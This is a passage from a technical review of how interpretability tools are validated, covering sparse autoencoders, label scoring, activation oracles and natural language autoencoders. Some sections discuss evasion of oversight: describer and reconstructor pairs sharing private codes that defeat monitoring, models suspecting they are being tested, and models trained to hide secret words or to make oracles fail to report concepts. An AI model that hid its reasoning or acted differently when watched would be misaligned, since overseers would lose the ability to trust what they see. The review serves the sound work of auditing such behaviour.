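A label therefore needs testing on a random sample of ordinary text, including texts that activate the feature only weakly, and on cases chosen to find its limits. For a feature labelled "France", the chosen cases could include passages in other languages, passages about Lyon that never name the country, and passages about French-speaking Belgium.

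### Reconstruction error and the model's loss

The first standard test, explained variance, measures how much of the activation the SAE preserves. It is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's average squared reconstruction error to the average squared error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than that guess.

An SAE might reconstruct most of an activation but lose a small part that matters to the model. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and compute

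$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{original}} - H_0}$$

where each $H$ is the model's loss at predicting the next token: with the reconstruction, with the original activation, and with zeros ($H_0$). If the three losses are 3.35, 3.0 and 10, the score is $6.65/7 = 0.95$. That sounds excellent, but the model's loss has risen by 0.35. The score is flattering because zeros damage the model so badly. It makes sense to report the raw increase as well.

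Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are the right ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, points out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using a single feature for each, yet explain nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues showed that this gap also appears with dictionaries of a realistic size. They made artificial 100-dimensional activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions, so they knew the true features. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of these three, had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

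When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, leaving out the rare ones, which may be the most interesting to someone looking for unusual behaviour. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models.

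### Scoring the labels

To test a label, researchers give it to a second language model and measure how well that model predicts the feature's activations. In detection, the model predicts which texts activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts per feature and measured accuracy. In simulation, the model predicts the feature's value at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. In fuzzing, the model receives texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives its scoring model an example with a label about the tight end position in American football. The marked tokens "tight end" fit this label, but "about" and "men", marked in a sentence about coaches, do not.

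A label that is too broad can still pass a detection test that uses random texts for comparison. The label "food and drink" would separate texts about champagne from random ones almost as well as the label "champagne" would. A stricter test would include near misses, such as texts about prosecco and beer.

The scores are also noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and calculated how much of the variance in scores came from stable differences between features. When only the random draw of example texts changed, stable differences accounted for 18% of the variance in detection scores on Pythia-160M and 7% on Apertus-8B. For simulation scores on Pythia, the share was indistinguishable from zero. For every score except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features from one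 draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

Averages hide how much individual features' scores vary between draws. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. The type of SAE never accounted for more than 11% of the variance, so a difference between two papers' scores may come from their procedures. Averaging over several draws is a better way to pick out well-labelled features. Detection was the most stable of the four scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested, while fuzzing was unreliable even when they only reworded the labels.

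### Scores that don't depend on the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different problem with fuzzing. A rule that counts marked tokens can score higher than language models without using the label. Chen studied stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In the activating texts, the software marks only tokens with fairly strong activations, but it sets the number of marks in the non-activating texts by counting weak activations too. The non-activating texts therefore have more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the activating texts.

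The rule is to answer "no" whenever a text has exactly as many marks as the software gives to non-activating texts. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, versus 0.838 for the language models. The rule needs that number of marks as an input, but a version that estimates it from the marks alone still scored higher than the language models on 500 new features (0.902 versus 0.844). This version's result on a small set of Gemma tests was inconclusive.

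A simulator can also score well without using the feature's label. Neuronpedia stores short windows of text around the strongest activation, which falls on the middle token in 91% of activating texts. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations.

The language models did not necessarily use these shortcuts. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that both kinds of text had similar marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score barely changed. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the label can score 0.97 on the same items.

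A useful control is to repeat the test with labels from other features. Chen did this for simulation, on windows cut at random positions. Jev, a commercial decision model, had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the correct labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B had 0.194 and 0.019. These gaps show that the predictions depended on the labels' content. Chen recommends always reporting the best score that a rule can get without the label.

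Chen also found a software error to check for, which was omitting the special token that the SAE needs at the beginning of each text. Adding the token raised the median correlation between locally computed activations and Neuronpedia's from 0.08 to 0.98.

### Training the dictionary again

If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder directions and its two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two smaller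 dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the others.

A feature with a good label may not reappear in another SAE. One Pythia feature had a detection score of 0.91 for a label about definite articles in legal language, but its closest match in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.27. On average, though, features that appeared in more SAEs had better label scores.

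Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they used a smaller model and dictionary and compared only decoder directions.

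Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensated for how rarely the unstable features were active. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, and 39% of their labels contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. They were not just noise, though, because together they occupied much the same part of activation space in every run, even though the individual features differed. A claim about a group of unstable features can therefore hold across runs even if a claim about any one of them does not.

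Users of a published dictionary can check whether a finding recurs in another dictionary trained independently on the same layer. But two dictionaries from the same collection may not be independent. For example, Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed.

### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures, because reconstruction and label scores don't show whether a dictionary is useful. Sparse probing checks whether a single feature can detect a concept such as positive sentiment. RAVEL tests editing by transferring some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model's outputs place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. Other measures check whether removing a few features removes one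 concept without affecting others.

The benchmark also measures feature absorption. SAEs are trained to use few features at a time, so an SAE may represent France with one feature instead of using one for France and another for European countries. Its "European country" feature then doesn't activate for France. In one example from the benchmark, a feature for words starting with S might activate on 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

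The SAEs with the best reconstructions were often not the best on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features in a nested series of dictionaries, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some rivals but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Some of this advantage disappeared on Pythia-160M, so it may depend on the model. Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, partly to fix flaws in the original Gemma Scope. Increasing the dictionary size generally improved reconstruction and label scores but made absorption worse. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one score, so the sensible choice is the dictionary that does best on the measure closest to the intended use.

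### Untrained models and random dictionaries

None of these scores shows how well an SAE would do on a model that had learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, especially with the larger models, fuzzing scores and reconstruction were similar for trained and random models. As a control, they replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and the fuzzing score fell to about chance.

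The labels for the random models could still be accurate, because tokens remain distinguishable in an untrained model. An SAE can find a feature for the word "champagne", and a label can predict that feature's activations very well.

Heap and colleagues could tell trained and random models apart by how a feature's activation is spread over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $i$. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models it stayed low. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, because a feature can respond to many tokens without representing any one concept.

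Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized part of the SAE. In the strictest versions, they fixed the decoder or encoder directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. A looser version let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. It nearly matched normal SAEs on label accuracy (0.88 against 0.90) and explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), and matched them on RAVEL.

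This result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it may seem, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still get 36% of its squared length from training. With the decoder completely fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the RAVEL score to about 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs. On sparse probing, however, an SAE with a completely random decoder matched the normal one at 0.70 in one comparison. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with almost any concept.

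Korznikov and colleagues present these results as criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. A researcher who reports a score for a new dictionary should also train the fixed-decoder version. Their training run for that version took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

### Comparison with plain probes

If SAE features correspond to concepts, they should help a probe, especially when there is little training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods improved performance when they used validation data to choose among the methods.

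Adding the SAE probes made average performance slightly worse. They also gave no meaningful advantage when training data was scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On texts that differed from the training data, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that an unfair comparison may explain an earlier Anthropic result that favoured SAE probes. When they let SAE probes use every token in a text but restricted ordinary probes to the last one, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of the datasets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when they also gave ordinary probes an effective way to combine tokens.

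SAE features can be meaningful even if they perform worse than an ordinary probe. The ordinary probe has an advantage because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the original activation does. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might help only a little. Their result is mainly a reason to use an ordinary probe when the concept is known and labelled examples are available.

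### Finding concepts nobody thought to label

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs in *Position*, arguing that the negative results come from tasks in which someone names the concept beforehand. An SAE can also suggest concepts nobody had thought of. For example, a researcher who wants to know why some headlines get more clicks can check which features predict clicks and then read their labels. To use an ordinary probe, the researcher would first need a list of candidate concepts.

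Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to find two problems with datasets. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset marks as correct. When three language models later labeled a sample of the dataset by majority vote, their labels differed from the dataset's in 25% of cases. Another feature distinguished AI-written texts from human ones but responded mainly to punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. Ordinary probes could reveal the same problems, but the researchers tried them only after they knew from the SAE what to look for.

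The distinction that Peng and colleagues draw is useful, and it also suggests how to validate a discovery. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, the concept is known, so the researcher can collect labelled texts, train an ordinary probe and run the usual controls. A wrong suggestion then wastes some time but doesn't become a false finding. This works only for concepts that the SAE suggests. SAEs miss rare features and absorb others, so a model may still represent something suspicious even when the SAE turns up nothing.

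### Neurons as an alternative

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a study of the MLP neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this view was too pessimistic. Neurons are part of the model, so they involve no reconstruction error and don't depend on the random seed used to train a separate dictionary.

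They first found that most neuron activity matters little, since setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each run increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. A description of a neuron can therefore focus on its strong activations. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which components activate the neuron and which ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one clearly dominant role. For example, one neuron usually responds to Colorado and rarely to tornadoes.

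AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easy. In a harder test, the researchers removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair. This test is better evidence because the score depends on the model's own performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) independently found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace how a model computes its outputs.

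Tigges and colleagues also compared their analysis of neurons' roles with random-direction baselines. This control matters because any direction has some texts that activate it most, and a language model can usually find something those texts have in common. If random directions also had equally few and equally clear roles, that result would come from the method rather than from anything special about neurons.

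A comparison of neurons with SAE features also has to treat weak activations the same way for both. *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early forum post, notes that SAE features have a learned threshold that sets weak activations to zero, which by itself could make them easier to label. Without the threshold, the features still seemed to do better than neurons and random directions. That result and Goodfire's used different models and methods of writing descriptions, so they don't settle which units are better. A direct test would apply the same threshold, texts and labelling method to neurons, SAE features and random directions in one model.

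## Validating tools that describe activations in sentences

Suppose a tool reads an activation from the champagne prompt and outputs "this text is about France". That sentence is easier to use than a list of words or a numbered feature, but the language model that wrote it could have inferred the country from what it learned in training about champagne, rather than reading it from the activation.

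Validating these tools therefore mostly means separating what the describing model (the describer) reads from what it adds.

### From patching to activation oracles

The earliest of these tools, Patchscopes and SelfIE (both 2024), need no training. They take an activation from the model under study (the target) and insert it into a second prompt, such as "The name of the country is", which a describer model, often another copy of the target, then completes. Researchers usually score Patchscopes generously. They insert the activation at each layer of the describer in turn and count a success if any output contains the answer (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). A 32-layer describer gets 32 attempts, so it can produce a correct answer, such as someone's favourite sport, by luck.

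LatentQA, also from 2024, fine-tunes the describer on activations paired with questions and answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this training to about a million examples of three kinds: answering questions about the instructions in a hidden system prompt, answering yes/no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The prediction examples need no labels, so any text can supply them.

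The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the code adds the activation $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This keeps the activation's direction and discards its length. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took the equivalent of only 10 hours on one H100 processor.

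### How an NLA learns without answers

An NLA learns by turning an activation into text and then reconstructing the activation from that text, so it doesn't need the known answers that question-answer training requires. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, and Chalnev (2026) independently developed a similar one in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

Training begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stops. The describer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and a second model, the reconstructor, learns to produce the activations from the summaries. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

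The main phase then repeats four steps:

1. The target reads some text, and the software collects activations from one layer.
2. The describer writes descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into a vector.
4. The software measures the squared distance between that vector and the original. The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly, while the describer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

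A penalty keeps the describer's wording close to the style of the warm start. The usual score is explained variance, as for SAEs. This was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the three Claude models. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens per activation, whereas a J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer. Using an NLA on every token is therefore impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

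### Why false text can give a good reconstruction

Even a perfect reconstruction score does not show that a description is accurate as a reader would understand it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that reconstruction scores stay the same if the describer relabels things consistently and the reconstructor reverses the relabelling. For example, if the describer swaps "France" and "Peru" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation, the reconstructions are as good as before, but a description that should say champagne comes from France will say it comes from Peru.

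Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which means that little of the information depended on the exact wording. But these changes would not reveal a code that swapped France and Peru. Denamganaï's test could detect such a swap because it uses a reconstructor from another NLA family that had never trained with the describer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor was no worse than the original at picking out true accounts from the descriptions. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better in some tests, which suggests that its describer and reconstructor shared some private conventions.

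In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) asked Claude for warm-start summaries that were related to the text but false, then trained an NLA as usual on Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, although a judge model rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. The NLA may have scored this high partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes that token, reached 67%.

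In another run, they added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. Training can evidently remove text that is the same for every activation, because it takes up space without helping reconstruction. But a false claim that varies with the activation can help reconstruction, so it can survive training.

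Training can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that when all vectors have length 1, the lowest expected error for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the error is 2 with or without it. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. "Horizontal" then earns a reward. On three open models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

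### How much of the text is wrong

Researchers call the invented content confabulation. To measure it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and check them against the input text. Zhang and Turner report that in this test, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

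Lek and colleagues audited the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found higher rates, with between 76% and 93% of claims contradicted or unsupported by the text. Yet a judge that was given only the descriptions answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the texts correctly, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can evidently convey a lot of correct information even when the text doesn't support most of its claims. The audit may also be too strict, because the judge that checked the claims was given only the text before the activation and could mark a correct report of what the model predicts next as unsupported.

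Results differ on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. In Zhang and Turner's normal run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with reconstruction quality (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). The studies used different models and judges, so anyone training an NLA should check claims at several checkpoints rather than just keep the one with the best reconstruction.

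### A describer that sees only the text

The most basic control is a text-only baseline, in which the same language model gets the same question with the input text in place of the activations. Li and colleagues ran this baseline on six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline and the LatentQA describer both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

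They then showed that a describer could succeed by recovering only the input text, a shortcut researchers call text inversion. They trained a model to rebuild the text from activations and had an ordinary Llama model answer from the rebuilt text. With activations from every token, this again averaged 64%. These questions therefore can't show that LatentQA describers do more than recover the text, although the result doesn't prove that they work this way.

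Activation oracles are especially prone to this problem because much of their training is predicting nearby tokens. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the public Qwen3 oracles and attributes many of their apparent successes to text inversion. Other answers were too vague to be wrong, and the oracles made up details when pressed for specifics. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes partial remedies, including better conversational data and activations from several layers, but expects replacing the token-prediction task to help most.

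Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably also do well on all their main NLA evaluations. They use those evaluations to compare NLAs with each other, and this limitation matters less for that purpose. Benchmarks such as CHIVE directly test whether a tool provides information beyond what is in the transcript.

### Facts that only the target knows

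A stronger test uses information that the text doesn't contain and the describer never learned. Li and colleagues built one, PersonaQA. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people, gave it prompts containing only a name, and asked the describer for facts such as the person's country. In the first version, the facts fit the stereotypes that go with each name. The second version shuffled the facts among the people, and the third used made-up facts that no describer could guess.

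The LatentQA describer scored 72% on the country question in the first version, 3% in the second and 0% in the third. When it read activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. So the 72% came largely from guessing the country from the name.

A reverse version of the test used a describer that had information about the invented people and a target that did not. A faithful describer would have scored zero, but this one scored 12% to 45%, depending on the attribute, because it presented its own information as the target's.

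Karvonen and colleagues obtained somewhat better results with activation oracles on their own version of the shuffled test. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model. It is hard to tell how high a tool that read activations perfectly would score, because the activations may hold the facts about the people only weakly. The fine-tuned target models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but were near chance on reworded yes/no questions.

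The oracles' results on secrets are the best evidence that they can recover information that is absent from the text. In one test, researchers trained 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed a hidden constraint, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Text inversion can't explain the secret-word result, since the word was not in the text. But almost four out of five answers in that test were wrong, and the wrong answers showed no sign of doubt.

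A useful null baseline is to ask the same question about the original Gemma, which has no secret word, and count how often the oracle's answer still includes one of the 20 words. The scoring rule also needs checking. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) counts "leafy" but not "foliage" as an exact match for "leaf", so it reports semantic matches separately. The paper studies oracles fine-tuned so that they fail to report particular concepts. An oracle that can report one secret word may therefore fail on another, so a positive control should use the concept of interest.

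### Swapped activations and near misses

A description can also seem accurate because it would fit many texts. Denamganaï tested for this with 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each one, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions that changed one or two claims. A judge model read the NLA's description and ranked the accounts. The judge also ranked them with a description from a different conversation, because the true account might stand out for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence. The result is

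$$\text{gain} = \frac{s - s_{\text{shuffled}}}{1 - s_{\text{shuffled}}},$$

where $s$ is the ranking score with the right description and 1 is a perfect score. If the judge scores 0.50 with shuffled descriptions and 0.56 with the right ones, the gain is $0.06/0.50$, or 12%.

That was the actual gain for Qwen, and for Gemma it was about 25%. The same judge gained 92% to 100% from reading the transcript. Identifying which of several conversations a description came from was much easier, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. A reader could probably use an NLA description of the champagne prompt to tell it apart from a prompt about tax law, but not reliably from one about the country that makes port.

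An activation oracle's answers gave a gain of 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. The comparison puts the oracle at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it was given one generic request and its strength is answering specific questions.

Lek and colleagues used pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared how likely a judge was to answer a question about one text correctly after reading that text's description and after reading the other text's description. The matching description typically made the right answer about 2 to 3 times as likely after the warm start, and 3 to 11 times as likely after a few hundred training steps. This looks better than Denamganaï's result, but many of the questions were about general properties such as topic, tense and sentiment. Both results fit the finding that NLAs are better at themes than at details.

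Denamganaï also gave the target multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt and asked the judge whether the target had chosen its answer because of the hint. A transcript can't show this, so the correct label came from running the target again without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. The absence of something from a description is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the activation.

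### Asking more than once

A describer's wording is partly random, so sampling again may reveal that a description was a guess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty samples gave the best-calibrated estimate, and tuning it took only five secret words with known answers. If the researcher can list the possible answers beforehand, having the oracle score each one works even better. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless on all four oracles tested.

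Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA descriptions from ten neighbouring tokens and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. They trusted these claims more when reading a transcript.

Checking whether samples agree can't reveal a mistake that the describer makes every time. For example, a describer that guesses a person's country from their name may give the same wrong answer in all twenty samples. Rewording the question helps detect errors that depend on the wording. Simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10% for the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained. A leading question also suggests an answer that the oracle can build a plausible story around, so "Which country is this about?" is a better test than "Is this about France?"

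### Editing the description

Researchers can use the reconstructor to test a single claim in an NLA description. They delete or change the claim, rebuild the activation from the edited description and measure how much worse the match becomes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened the match more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

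*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls a claim in a description grounded if reversing it makes the reconstructed activation less accurate. Accuracy is scored on a scale where zero means the reconstruction matches the original activation no better than it matches unrelated ones. A grounded claim can still be false. For example, if the describer and reconstructor both used "Peru" to mean France, "Peru" would be strongly grounded in the champagne description. The edit that reverses a claim must leave the rest of the description unchanged, because a careless edit can make the claim seem several times more grounded than it is.

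Researchers can also test an edit on the target model itself. In the carrot couplet, the NLA described a plan to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, rebuilt both versions and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two vectors:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}}),$$

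where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", although only about half of the attempts succeeded. Replacing the activation outright with the rebuilt one did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. It did on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might promote that word in any context. The experiment with rewards for even numbers avoids this problem because the edit changed "reward" to "penalty" without mentioning a particular answer. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector.

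Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker interpretation, that the vector carries the content of the edit and the model reacts as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. Their objection seems right, because the experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. All three could respond in the same way.

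The same question arises for the NLA's most prominent use, detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. Nobody can check this suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the NLA's descriptions changed when they should. They used the NLA to describe activations at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10, Opus 4.6 never voiced a suspicion. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations. Steering towards or away from awareness of testing moved the share of flagged transcripts in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged.

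These results make it likely that the NLA detects something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld point out that it could be detecting the artificial style of the prompts, which would change in the same way under all three manipulations. The NLA also missed cases on a blackmail evaluation. The model openly said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged, and even the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to such statements did not mention the suspicion.

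### Does a model read itself best?

Most describers start as copies of the model they describe. The privileged access hypothesis is that this gives them an advantage. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025. They trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, using existing SAE labels as the correct answers, then tested the models on features and whole activations absent from the training data.

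| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with feature labels | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The first column is a judge's rating of how well each description matches the existing label. The second is the correlation, times 100, between the real activation strengths and those predicted from the description.

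Llama-3.1-8B explained its own activations better than Qwen or the much larger Llama explained them, but two closely related models did about as well. A learned translation of the target's activations into the larger model's format, applied before training, also closed much of the gap. The advantage therefore seems to come more from similar activations than from a model's special access to itself. Reading across model families was even harder in the 2025 study behind PersonaQA. A LatentQA describer based on Ministral scored 0% to 20% on Llama's activations, while one based on Llama scored 41% to 84%.

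Agreement with SAE labels is limited evidence that a description is true, because the labels are unreliable. The explainer study's other two tasks have better reference answers, which come from experiments. One task is to predict how patching an activation would change the output, and the other is to predict how removing part of the prompt would change it. On these tasks too, models explained themselves better than other models explained them. With only 0.8% of the training examples, self-explanation matched the method of looking up the most similar feature.

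But a describer copied from the target model also shares the target's knowledge, which makes guessing harder to detect. The PersonaQA describer began to name the invented people's attributes, with 15% to 33% accuracy, only after it had learned about those people itself. In Anthropic's auditing benchmark, the NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, so the describer could have known that model's secret from its own weights. One check is to give the same describer activations from a model that never learned the secret. If the describer still reports the secret, it is drawing on its own knowledge.

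## Testing tools against planted answers and against the transcript alone

An NLA description of a real conversation is hard to mark right or wrong because nobody knows everything the activation contains. Researchers can instead plant a known answer in a model and check whether a tool finds it. They can also give the tool to someone who has already read the conversation and measure whether it helps them predict what the model will do. Some tools have done fairly well on planted answers, but in a large 2026 test, three of them did not improve predictions over reading the transcript alone.

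### Models built to follow a known algorithm

Writing the algorithm first gives the most complete set of known answers to test a tool against. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so its user knows which component computes each step. But compiled weights are unrealistic, and a tool that works on them may fail on a trained model. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers to follow Tracr's algorithms, which produced weights and activations similar to those of naturally trained models.

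Their starting point was an existing method called interchange intervention training. The researcher first assigns each step $s$ of the algorithm to a component $c$ of the network. During training, the network $f$ processes an input $x$, but with the value of $c$ copied from a run on another input $x'$. The output should match what the algorithm $A$ gives when step $s$ also takes its value from $x'$:

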